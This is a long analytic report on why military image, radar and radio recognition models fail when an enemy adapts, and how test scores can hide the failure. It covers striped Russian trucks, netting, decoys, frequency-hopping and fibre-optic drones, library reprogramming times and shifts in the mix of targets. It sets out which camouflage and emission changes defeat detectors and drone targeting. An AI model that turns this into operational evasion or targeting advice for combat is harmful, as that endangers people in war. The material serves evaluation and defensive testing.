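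The same stripes matter less when the picture is clearer. A green truck at close range might have a z of 4.6, which is a confidence of 99%. Stripes that lower z by the same 3 points would bring it to 1.6, or 83%, and the model would still report the truck. A test on sharp pictures taken from nearby could therefore show that stripes hardly matter, even though a drone searching from further away would miss most of the striped trucks.

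A detector's confidence doesn't always fall when a vehicle's appearance changes. The new look may resemble something else in the training data, and the detector may label a turtle tank "building" with 90% confidence. An engineer who watches only for a drop in confidence would miss this kind of error.

### Radar tests on different T-72s

The oldest public measurements of how well software recognises vehicles that differ from its training examples come from radar. In the 1990s the US military's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the public images show ten types of vehicle from all sides, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *New SAR target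 recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) adds that an aircraft from Sandia National Laboratories took the images at 0.3-metre resolution, and that a separate public set covers eight variants of one tank, the Soviet T-72.

Researchers who use these images distinguish standard operating conditions, where the training and test images are similar, from extended operating conditions, where they differ in some important way, such as the angle of view, the position of movable parts or the version of the vehicle. But researchers have defined so many sets of conditions that results from different papers are hard to compare, according to a survey of the field in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020).

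A comparison within one study avoids that problem. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), a thesis, ran five recognition methods through three tests. All the training images came from a radar angled down at 17 degrees. The standard test covered ten types of vehicle and used the same individual vehicles as in training, but imaged at 15 degrees. The methods' average accuracy ranged from 88 to 95%. In the variant test, there were only four types to choose from, and every test image showed one of five T-72s. The methods correctly identified 77 to 85% of these images.

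The averages understate the drop, because the standard test includes vehicles that are harder to recognise than a T-72. The methods recognised that test's T-72s 93 to 96% of the time. In the variant test, they recognised the two hardest tanks, serial numbers A63 and A64, 68 to 81% of the time. Each method's accuracy was 15 to 28 percentage points lower on these two tanks, although it had six fewer wrong answers to choose from.

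The thesis lists the tank s7 as both a training vehicle and one of the five variants. If the methods had trained on s7, they should have recognised it about as well as in the standard test, but they recognised it only 82 to 88% of the time. Perhaps s7 was missing from the training data for this test. If it was included, the average for the variants is too favourable, because the methods had already seen one of the five.

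These tanks were different examples of the same model, and that difference alone considerably reduced the methods' accuracy, though none of the tanks had been modified to deceive a radar. A change of viewpoint reduced accuracy even more. In the thesis's tests on familiar vehicles, the methods averaged 68 to 80% accuracy when the angle was 30 degrees instead of 17. An error on a modified vehicle in a new scene or from a new angle may therefore have little to do with the modification.

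All five methods are older than today's neural networks, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The result also applies much more to cages than to painted stripes. Radar echoes depend on shape and material, so a metal cage changes them, but ordinary paint has little effect.

### Detector confidence as a measure of camouflage

Armies usually test camouflage by asking people to find it, which is slow. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, tried a detector instead. Most of them work at TNO, which also ran the vehicle tests described earlier. They took a small, fast version of YOLO that others had trained to recognise people and treated lower confidence as a sign of better camouflage.

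The main experiment used images of the same man, in the same pose, pasted into a photo of Dutch dunes and a photo of an Amsterdam street. Each suit he wore took its colouring from either the dunes or the street, and was either one plain colour or an irregular pattern with the statistics of natural textures. Half of the suits also had shading. Few tests of military vehicles are this well controlled. The man, the pose and the two backgrounds stayed the same, so any difference in results between suits must come from the suits.

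The detector's average confidence was 0.85 for the plain suits and 0.55 for the patterned ones. Colour mattered less, with an average of 0.63 for suits that matched the colours of their surroundings and 0.77 for the others. Shading on the suit raised the confidence when the man was near, presumably because it made his arms and body easier to tell apart.

Six people then searched for the man in 64 of these pictures. When the detector's confidence was low, they took longer to find him (a correlation of −0.65). When it was high, they could recognise him further out in their peripheral vision (0.76). The detector was therefore a fair substitute for human observers on average. In a film of a soldier walking through a forest, the correlation with peripheral recognition fell to 0.58. The correlation with search time was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the soldier was so obvious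 that everyone found him at once.

The exception, a high-contrast pattern in dune colours, is more relevant to striped trucks. It lowered the detector's confidence far more than it hindered the human observers, mainly at close range. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the pattern broke up the shape of the body, so that an arm seemed to be missing. A person can recognise someone from a few parts, but this detector apparently needed most of the body. From far away the pattern was too fine to matter, and the detector did about as well as with a plain suit. This result contradicts the simplified calculation above, in which a close target is always easier to detect. That calculation assumes that stripes remove the same amount of evidence at every distance, but this pattern removed more at close range.

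A mean confidence of 0.55 also doesn't determine the detection rate. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector would find nobody if it gave every man 0.55, but would find half of them if it gave half 0.99 and the rest 0.11. Van der Burg and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0001 because they wanted a score for as many pictures as possible. A drone with such a low threshold would probably report many false detections.

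### Foliage, nets and covers on armoured vehicles

The closest public test on military vehicles comes from the same organisation, with Radboud University. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of vehicles without camouflage, 24 for each of 15 types. They tested it on 190 new pictures of seven of these types without camouflage and on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. They measured mean average precision, which averages the score described earlier over all vehicle types and over stricter and looser limits on how closely the box must fit. They trained the detector three times from different random starts and averaged the results.

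| Test pictures | Number | Score after training on plain vehicles | Score after adding artificial camouflage to the training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The detector lost about 30 points on camouflaged vehicles. Foliage and netting lowered its score the most, which Stein and colleagues attribute to the broken outline, which leaves the detector fewer edges and shapes to use. Multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, mostly change its surface and not its shape, and they lowered the score by about 11 points. The comparison is a little uneven because the pictures with covers show only four of the seven vehicle types, and these four may be easier or harder to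 detect than the rest.

If the explanation is right, cages and shells should reduce a detector's accuracy more than stripes do, because they change the vehicle's real outline. But stripes add strong false edges, which the covers in this test may not have done. There seems to be no published test on caged tanks or striped trucks that would settle the question.

The detector's main difficulty was naming the vehicle type, so a drop of 30 points does not mean that 30% more vehicles go undetected. The pictures are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle usually remains clearly visible, and six of the seven types have a turret, a barrel and tracks. The same netting would probably affect a drone less if it only had to recognise armoured vehicles, but the drone would see them from above and from much further away, where finding them at all is harder.

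The last column of the table shows an attempt to repair the detector without new photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add foliage, nets or covers to the training pictures, then trained the detector on a mix of real and edited ones. This recovered 13 of the 30 lost points and did not lower the score on plain vehicles. Drawing black bars across the training pictures recovered about 6 points, so part of the benefit comes from teaching the detector to handle partly hidden vehicles.

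But the edited pictures have to be realistic. The editing model's training data apparently included many nets and branches but few multi-spectral covers, so it imitated the covers poorly. With these imitations, the detector's score on real covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though both figures vary by several points between training runs and the drop may be chance. When Stein and colleagues first gave the editing model 14 pairs of pictures with and without real covers, the detector's score rose to as much as 79.8, which suggests that a few good examples of a new appearance can help more than many pictures edited without them.

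### The striped trucks of 2026

In spring 2026 Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American attack drone made of polystyrene that reportedly costs $6,000. It became part of a campaign against Russian supplies up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilian vehicles also use. According to RFE/RL, an operator picks a target, which the drone's AI may have flagged. The drone then flies into it without further steering, so one person could supervise several Hornets at a time.

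The first reports of painted trucks came at the end of May. According to the Ukrainian news site United24 Media, the outlet Defense Express described a truck with contrasting geometric stripes on 30 May. The next day a Russian military blogger posted a photo of a KamAZ truck with stripes over nearly everything, including the wheels, and called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. Journalists soon called it dazzle camouflage, after the geometric patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Those patterns were meant to make it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and course, which they needed to aim a torpedo.

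Todd Humphreys, the Texas specialist who described the trucks as "out of distribution", also told RFE/RL that any one paint job would have a "brief shelf life". He said engineers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain the model, and the Russians could then change the paint, forcing the engineers to start again. Geert De Cubber, at Belgium's military academy, was sure that the stripes would affect a detector if its training data had none. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, said the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but would not give specifics.

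This evolution had probably not begun by 1 June. RFE/RL thought it might have, because a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern had appeared after the zebra stripes, but Newdick described both patterns on that date, two days after the Defense Express report. In two days Ukraine could hardly have collected pictures of the stripes, retrained its models and fielded them, with time left for Russia to notice and respond. More likely, different units painted their trucks differently from the start. This is worse for testers than an orderly sequence of patterns, because a model retrained on stripes would have had to recognise swirls as soon as it was fielded.

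How well the paint works is unknown. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a notice from Humphreys's own laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, says that experts confirm the effect, but it relies on the remarks to RFE/RL and contains no measurement. Measuring the effect in the field would require comparing how often drones flag striped and green trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Ukraine may well have such figures, but it has not published any.

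Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which republishes a France 24 report, quotes a pro-Russian blogger who thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology also quoted in the report, said that Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones, and that stripes don't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of RUSI was more cautious. He thought much depends on how the drone combines the two cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off or is combined with other thermal camouflage.

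Stripes also make a truck much easier for people to see. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remote human operators still fly the drones. Some experts think the Hornet can find and hit a target by itself, but Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike. The paint could therefore be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on how closely an operator watches the video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flags 40% of striped trucks and the operator spots 80% of those it misses. Together they find 88%. If the operator is watching four drones at once and spots only 20% of the missed trucks, they find 52%.

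Newdick likewise supposes that the Russians want to avoid detection during a drone's search and care less about its final approach. Once an operator has picked out a truck, the drone only has to follow that patch of the image and doesn't need to classify the truck. High-contrast stripes may even make the truck easier to follow.

The paint can also make Russian vehicles easier to identify. Very little else on a road in occupied Ukraine has zebra stripes, so a model could be retrained to look for the pattern and treat whatever carries it as Russian. On roads shared with civilian traffic, stripes would be a better cue than green paint, which some civilian lorries also have. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University expects Ukraine to update its algorithms once it has encountered enough painted trucks. Modern Ghana also quotes Marijan's warning that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag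 a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A test of the retrained model therefore has to include civilian vehicles with bold markings, or it could show that the detection rate has recovered but miss the false alarms.

Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images may be too high. Stein and colleagues trained a usable detector on 360 pictures and recovered part of the performance it lost to foliage and nets without training it on any real pictures of the new camouflage. But their detector had already learned from very large collections of civilian images, and it worked on close-ups. A small model on a $6,000 drone could need many more pictures. Even if retraining takes few pictures, an army may not think it worthwhile. Newdick, citing Moore, notes that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once the next camouflage pattern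 appeared.

### Decoys

Decoys make a vehicle's appearance less reliable evidence that a real vehicle is there, even though the real vehicles look the same as before. In the war in Ukraine, the decoys most relevant to image recognition are the aircraft outlines painted on Russian bases, mentioned earlier, and similar outlines of submarines. The number of missiles that have hit these decoys is not public.

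Suppose an airfield has 20 real aircraft and a model finds 90% of them, or 18. Russia then paints 10 aircraft outlines, and the model can't tell them from real aircraft, so it reports 9 of those as well. Its detection rate is still 90%, as in the test, but a third of its 27 detections are now painted outlines. The probability that a picture with something aircraft-shaped in the middle shows a real aircraft has dropped from nearly one to two thirds. This is a concept shift like the one with the white vans, but the mix of pictures also changes, because more of them now have something aircraft-shaped in the middle.

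Burned-out vehicles cause the same problem as decoys, though no one intends them to deceive. A wreck can look much like a working truck, and a drone that strikes one is wasted. The War Zone has described hypothetical drones that distinguish moving vehicles from parked ones to avoid this, but they would also ignore any working truck that was parked.

Retraining helps if the decoy looks different from the real thing in the image. For example, an aircraft painted on the ground casts no shadow, and a model can learn to use that if the images are sharp and the sun is out. If there is no visible difference, more training on the same kind of image will not help, and the army needs a thermal image, a view from the side or a report from someone on the ground.

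Decoys can also cause errors in the test labels. The people who label new test images work from the same pictures as the model, so they may mark the painted outlines as aircraft. The model would then appear to have found 27 of 30 aircraft with no false alarms. Its score would be as good as before, even though the army would still be firing a third of its missiles at painted outlines.

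## Changes to radio and radar emissions

An army can also find a tank, a drone or an air-defence battery by the signals it transmits. Paint and nets don't hide these signals, and a receiver can often detect a radar from much further away than a camera could see it. But software controls many of a modern transmitter's settings, so an enemy can change the signals without modifying the vehicle, and can sometimes change them on every vehicle at once.

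### What an emitter gives away

An emitter is anything that transmits, such as a radar, a radio or a drone's video link. A receiver can measure the signal's frequency, which is the number of waves per second, and its timing, such as the set intervals at which many radars send short pulses. It can also measure the modulation, which is how the transmitter varies the wave to carry data or to measure distance more finely. Received power is weaker evidence of the emitter's type than these measurements, because it also depends on how far away the emitter is and where its antenna points.

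A signal library is a stored set of known emitters that a receiver compares with the signals it detects. In the simplest form, each entry gives a range for each measurement. An invented entry for a search radar might cover frequencies from 9,350 to 9,450 MHz, pulses of 0.9 to 1.1 microseconds, and gaps of 990 to 1,010 microseconds between pulses. If every measurement falls inside its range, the receiver reports that radar. If no entry fits, it reports an unknown emitter.

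Engineers train a learned classifier on labelled recordings, and it finds its own differences between the classes. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, explains that a drone control link that jumps between channels appears as scattered narrow peaks, while a video link fills a wide, flat band. The classifier can learn these patterns, but it can also learn things unrelated to the drone, such as the Wi-Fi near the test site.

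If the enemy reprograms its search radars to leave 1,200 microseconds between pulses, a receiver that identified 95% of them yesterday will identify none today, because its library entry for that radar only covers intervals up to 1,010 microseconds. A truck painted with stripes usually keeps its outline and proportions, so a camera model can still use those to detect it. Trucks also have to be painted one at a time, so the model's overall detection rate falls gradually. But new software can reach every radar in a few days, taking the share that use the new interval from zero to 100% with hardly any warning.

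A learned classifier might handle the longer gap better because it can weigh several features. But it can't recognise a signal on a frequency its receiver doesn't cover.

Hardware limits how much emissions can change. An antenna and amplifier work only over a certain range of frequencies, and some older radars have settings that software cannot change. Within those limits, an army can program a new mode in peacetime and not transmit it until a war starts, so no earlier recording will contain it.

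### Drone links in Ukraine from 2023 to 2026

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* traces how drone signals changed over time, using interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, manufacturers, officials and experts. In 2023, small attack drones mainly used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz, where cheap commercial radios work, so jammers could concentrate on those bands. Most analogue video links also used one main frequency, so a soldier with a portable receiver could watch the drone's video and see where it was heading. A radio detector had little spectrum to search, and recordings of a few common radios would have made a reasonable test set.

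Jamming gave drone makers a reason to change frequencies. In 2024 and 2025, drone radio links spread beyond the two old bands, which lie between 860 and 930 MHz, to a range running from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz. A receiver that takes in 100 MHz at a time could watch both old bands at once, but covering 300 to 1,200 MHz requires nine such receivers, or one that spends a ninth of its time on each slice. A jammer that spreads its power over that whole range, instead of from 860 to 930 MHz, puts about a thirteenth as much on each channel. Molloy reports that jamming along the front still leaves gaps.

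Test data did not keep up with this move. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes three public collections of drone recordings. Two cover bands around 915 MHz, 2.4 GHz and 5.8 GHz, and the third covers only 2.4 GHz. A detector can do well on all three without ever receiving a signal from a drone at 450 MHz. Armies presumably have better recordings but don't publish them.

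Over the same period, drone makers replaced analogue video with digital links, some of which hop between frequencies. If a scanning receiver has a one-in-nine chance of catching each short burst, it has a 91% chance of catching at least one burst in 20. It can therefore still detect a transmission, but it captures much less of the signal needed to identify the type of transmitter. Recordings of drones that stay on one channel don't test identification under these conditions.

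A growing number of drones also carry Ukrainian SIM cards, which let the pilot steer them over the ordinary mobile network. To a radio detector, such a drone may look much like a phone, just as soldiers in white civilian vans may look like civilians. More recordings of these drones will help the detector only if their transmissions differ in some way from a phone's.

Fibre-optic control removes the radio signal altogether, because the drone sends its video through a thin glass cable that it unrolls behind it. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare, first documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024. Molloy writes that Ukraine replicated them a week later, but that can't mean they were in widespread use by then. One of Molloy's interviewees says that their company built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that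 large-scale production of the fibre began only in 2024–2025. By January 2026 these drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports give a range of 40 to 50 kilometres.

Nobody can jam the cable of a fibre-optic drone, and the Lowy Institute notes that these drones are also harder to detect because they don't transmit. If a radio detector finds 90% of radio-controlled drones and 30% of the enemy's drones switch to fibre, it finds only 63% of the total. Yet its test score stays at 90%, even if the testers record new signals at the front every week, because drones that don't transmit never appear in the recordings. Retraining on those recordings can't restore the lost detections for the same reason. To measure the drop, the testers need a separate count of the drones that arrived, perhaps from sightings or wreckage.

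Radio-controlled drones remain in use, partly because the cable on wired drones is heavy and catches on trees. One soldier told Molloy that their unit often sends a single drone to destroy the jammer before sending the rest. The share of drones that radio detectors can pick up may therefore vary widely along the front, but Molloy gives no figures.

### Skydio's X2 and X10D

The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to requirements from the early 2010s, with static frequencies. Ukraine has used the military version, the X2D, since 2022, according to Shephard Media's *Skydio launches AI-powered X10D small reconnaissance UAV*. A drone like this can pass every test in its requirements and still lose its link at the front, because the people who wrote the requirements did not anticipate the jammers Russia would use in 2022. Static frequencies also make a drone easier to find with a signal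 library. A Russian unit that had recorded a few X2s would have had a good idea of which frequencies to monitor for the others.

Its successor, the X10D, watches for interference and moves to a clearer channel during flight. Unmanned Systems Technology (2024) reported the first deliveries in March of that year. Skydio says the feature can help avoid "many common jamming attempts" but gives no success rate. A data sheet from Skydio (2024) lists two radio options that together offer seven frequency ranges between 1,790 and 5,850 MHz. At least three of these ranges fall between 915 MHz and the 2.4 GHz band, a gap that the public recordings don't cover.

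Some drones change their signal when jammed, so a recording from a quiet test range won't show the change. The German Vector, a reconnaissance drone with more than 500 systems in Ukraine, scans for another frequency when jammed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. To get realistic data, a tester has to jam the drone while recording it, preferably with the jammers it will face in use.

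About two years passed between the X2D's arrival in Ukraine and the first X10D deliveries. That is far longer than the two weeks to three months that analysts give for a cycle of adaptation. A Russian library entry for the X2 may have stayed accurate for most of that time. Entries for drones that front-line workshops rebuild every month would have gone out of date much faster.

### How an air force updates its library

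Air forces had this problem long before anyone trained a neural network on radio signals. A fighter's warning receiver has to identify a missile battery's radar in seconds, so its library of radar signals has to be current. The US Department of the Air Force manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) describes how to keep the library up to date.

Intelligence agencies collect signals from foreign emitters, and analysts or software flag any that differ from the database. The database also includes American and commercial emitters, since a receiver has to distinguish them from threats. Aircrews also report signals that their equipment handled badly. Other specialists then assess whether a flagged signal is a real mode of the enemy system, but engineers at the reprogramming centre start work without waiting for the answer.

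The engineers work out how the change affects each piece of equipment. They may decide to do nothing, have crews change their tactics, rewrite the data, or change or replace the hardware. They test new data in a laboratory and sometimes in flight, then send it out over a classified network. Commanders decide whether to load it, and units report back after loading it.

In an emergency, the engineers send out the new data before checking that it works with the ground equipment that crews use to load and test it. Aronson, in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, describes a later attempt to manage such shortcuts with a risk matrix, in which commanders can see how much risk they accept by using a file that engineers prepared quickly.

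### Official turnaround times

The published figures range from three hours to 15 months, mostly because they cover different jobs. The manual sets goals for urgent and emergency changes. The three-hour goal comes from the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the Air Force set up in 2021 to do this work faster. Its commander at the time, Colonel Joshua Koslov, called three hours "our moonshot" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 15-month figure is for the F-35 fighter and comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office.

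| Job | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates for F-15s and B-52s under the older practice | Every 3 months | Fixed schedule | Next update |
| Urgent change | 72 hours (goal) | Someone has validated the need for a change | Flying units have the data |
| Emergency change | 24 hours (goal) | Someone has validated the need for a change | The centre releases the data |
| 350th Wing's target | 3 hours (goal) | The wing receives intelligence on a new threat | The system can have its update |
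| Fully verified F-35 mission data for a new software version | 12 to 15 months | The laboratory starts work in summer 2017 | Delivery for operational testing |

The time limits in these goals all start after the enemy first uses the new signal. If an air force needs ten days to notice a new radar mode and confirm that it is real, a 24-hour update still leaves its aircraft with an outdated library for 11 days. The retraining delay, which runs from the first appearance of a change to a tested update in use, is therefore longer than the time limit in any of these goals.

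In June 2024 Koslov said that more than half of the wing's systems had met or beaten the three-hour deadline. Breaking Defense calculates this as at least 35 of about 70 systems, but Koslov did not say which ones. He spoke after an internal exercise that focused on command and control, according to Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*. His statement is good evidence that the wing can move quickly in an exercise, but weaker evidence of how fast it would be in a war, when the enemy would be attacking its communications.

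In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* (December 2024), Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, declined to give current reprogramming times. The article explains that engineers get the F-35's sensor data only after the aircraft has landed. A signal that a pilot meets early in a long flight could be hours old before anyone starts to analyse it. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases, but does not give the times before and after.

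The F-35 relies on a mission data load, a set of files for each region that its sensors use to find and identify signals. In a 2016 exercise, urgent reprogramming took twice as many hours as the Air Force standard allows. DOT&E reported in its 2020 review that the laboratory still could not test new loads under realistic conditions. Each of its two test lines had eight high-quality channels for simulating enemy signals, while a 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. The F-35 programme office had also cut or eliminated money for flight tests of new loads, which left only laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate. Since then, the unit that prepares the files has halved its production time for Marine Corps F-35s, according to a Navy press release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The release doesn't say whether the tests have improved.

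### Learned classifiers on later recordings

Most comparable tests of learned classifiers come from radio fingerprinting, which tries to recognise an individual transmitter by tiny flaws in its hardware. Researchers record the same devices on different occasions without deliberately changing anything, so any drop in accuracy shows how fast a classifier can go out of date even when no enemy is adapting.

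The loss of accuracy is sometimes very large. In *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026), an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to about 40% as the time between the training and test recordings grew, while a version that took the device's temperature into account stayed above 97%. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites an earlier result in which accuracy dropped from 85% to 9% when the training and test recordings came from different environments.

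Other classifiers hold up well, especially if their training data are varied. *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) trained three networks on recordings of six transmitters over three days and tested them on a day about a week later. They scored 88 to 94%, which the paper attributes mainly to the 12 different receivers in the training data. However, the same receivers made the test recordings. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) tested on receivers not used in training, and accuracy on later days was 65 to 70% in one configuration. With five receivers in training, it averaged 79%. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), moving to another day reduced performance by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

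Two occasions are too few to show how quickly accuracy falls. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), a benchmark of satellite signals, trains a classifier on the first seven days of recordings, then tests it separately on each date from day 8 to day 32 without updating it. An army could do the same with enemy radars to see whether accuracy falls gradually or drops on a particular date, as it might after a software change.

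For drones, the public scores may be wrong even before an enemy adapts. Researchers usually cut a few long recordings into thousands of short segments and divide these at random between training and test. A classifier can then recognise the recording instead of the drone. Shulman tested this on a public dataset with four recordings of each of two drone types. With random segments, the classifier scored 0.74 out of 1 at telling the types apart. The score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give, when the test used whole recordings that the classifier had not seen. Shulman gives a margin of 0.016 for that figure, which is probably too small because it treats the segments as independent when they come from only eight recordings.

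Detection of whether a drone was present was hardly worse, with a score of 0.98 either way. But the dataset has only one recording without a drone, so parts of it had to appear in both the training and test data, and the true score could be lower.

If a classifier scores 0.74 in such a test and 0.46 at the front, analysts could wrongly attribute the drop to enemy adaptation, when new recordings of the same two drones would also have caused it. Other public data could lead to the same mistake. *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) notes that one collection records each of its seven drone types from a single drone, at 20 to 150 metres. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) presents a detector for the video signals of small attack drones. Its test set comes from the same pool of samples as its training set, though it also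 reports live trials.

### Adding a signal to a library and to a network

When an engineer adds a radar to an emitter library, the other entries stay the same. The new entry causes problems only where its ranges overlap with those of another emitter, and a computer can list these overlaps. In a library of 500 emitters, the engineer might find three overlaps and retest four entries, the new one and the three it overlaps with.

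A neural network uses the same internal numbers for all its classes instead of storing a separate entry for each, so training it on one new radar can change its answers for the 500 it was already trained on. In an invented example, a network recognises 95% of the old signals and none of the new one, which makes up 1% of what it receives. After retraining, it recognises 95% of the new signal but only 93% of the old ones, so its overall rate drops from 94% to 93%. The update may still be worth having if the new radar guides missiles, but a test on the new signal alone would miss the drop on the old ones.

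Updates to conventional software can also break functions that used to work. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from its review of 2025, counts 17 new deficiency reports on one version of the aircraft's software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. But a library's mission data are easier to separate from the program that uses them, so engineers can update the entry for one radar without rewriting everything else.

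A library can also return "unknown" for a signal it doesn't contain, which starts the search for a new entry. A standard classifier instead assigns every signal to one of the classes it was trained on, however strange the signal. Researchers are working on classifiers that can reject unfamiliar signals, including the drone signals in *Cognitive Fusion*. But *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* found that, for some pairs of receivers, unfamiliar signals were still often mistaken for known ones.

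Learned systems can still get quick updates. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, according to CSIS. Its developers then update all the stations remotely. A week is slow compared with the Air Force's goals, but those goals exclude the time needed to collect data. CSIS doesn't report whether Zvook still recognises older types as well after an update.

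Engineers can also combine the two approaches. They use a fixed network only to turn each recording into a short list of numbers, then store a typical list for each emitter. They can add an emitter by storing a new list, without changing the old ones. This works as long as the network detects whatever makes the new signal different. If it gives a new missile radar the same numbers as a harbour radar, storing another list can't separate them, and the engineers have to retrain the network and test every emitter again.

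## Changes to tactics and to the mix of forces

An enemy can make a model less useful by sending more of the targets the model is bad at finding, without repainting a vehicle or reprogramming a radar. Suppose a model finds 95% of tanks, 85% of trucks and 50% of motorcycles, and these rates never change. The table shows how many of every 100 targets it finds in each of two hypothetical armies.

| Target | Detection rate | Old mix | Found | New mix | Found |
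|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 95% | 40 | 38 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Trucks | 85% | 50 | 42.5 | 35 | 29.75 |
| Motorcycles | 50% | 10 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| All | | 100 | 85.5 | 100 | 64.5 |

The overall detection rate drops from 85.5% to 64.5%, although the model detects each class as well as it did in the test. This is called label shift. An analyst who has the detection rate for each class can calculate the new overall rate from the new mix without any new pictures, but the overall score of 85.5% isn't enough to do this.

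Even separate rates may be too imprecise. A test set of 1,000 targets in the old mix has only 100 motorcycles, so the 50% rate for motorcycles has a margin of error of about ten points. That error shifts the overall rate by about six points either way in the new mix, but only one in the old mix, where testers would have little reason to photograph more motorcycles.

The analyst also has to estimate the new mix, and the model's own detections give a biased estimate. Motorcycles make up 60% of the new army but only 47% of the model's detections, because it misses half of them. An analyst who took the mix from the detections would put the overall detection rate at 69.5%, which is five points too high. Dividing each class's count by its detection rate corrects the bias, as long as those rates still hold.

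### From armoured columns to motorcycles

Russia invaded in February 2022 with long columns of armoured vehicles. The General Staff of Ukraine's armed forces keeps a running estimate of Russian losses by type. *The General Staff of the Armed Forces of Ukraine Has Renewed Losses* (2022), a notice from GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, gives the totals for the first 39 days. The November 2026 figures are the difference between the totals in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 1, 2026* (2026) and *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 30, 2026* (2026).

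| Type | 24 February to 3 April 2022 | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 644 (17%) | 77 (0.5%) |
| Other armoured vehicles | 1,830 (48%) | 434 (3%) |
| Unarmoured vehicles, including fuel tankers | 1,325 (35%) | 13,749 (96%) |

Tank losses fell from more than 16 a day to fewer than three, while losses of unarmoured vehicles rose from 34 a day to 474. These are one side's estimates of the other's losses, and Ukrinform's *Russian forces lost about 18,000 personnel* (2022) reported the General Staff's warning that heavy fighting made counting difficult. But errors of a few tens of percent would not reverse either trend.

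Losses also depend on what Ukraine attacks. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads*, attributes the vehicle losses to the campaign against supply routes. Russia had plenty of trucks behind the front in 2022, but Ukraine had few weapons that could attack them individually. So the table partly reflects a change in Ukraine's weapons rather than in Russia's army. This makes little difference for a model on a Ukrainian drone, because its results depend on the mix of targets it flies over, and that mix has changed whatever the cause.

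A more serious gap is that the General Staff does not list motorcycles, buggies or cars separately. With the invented rates above and 95% for all armour, a model would find 91.5% of the 2022 mix and about 85% of the November 2026 mix if every unarmoured vehicle was a truck. If 60% of the unarmoured vehicles in November were instead motorcycles and cars that it finds half the time, it would find 65% of the November mix. The breakdown needed to tell whether such a model's detection rate would fall by 6 points or 26 isn't public.

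Counts based on photographs don't fill this gap. *Attack On Europe* (Oryx, 2022), a list of Ukrainian losses compiled by volunteer analysts, includes only equipment with photo or video evidence and leaves out civilian vehicles. It therefore provides good evidence on tanks but doesn't cover the cars that have replaced some of them.

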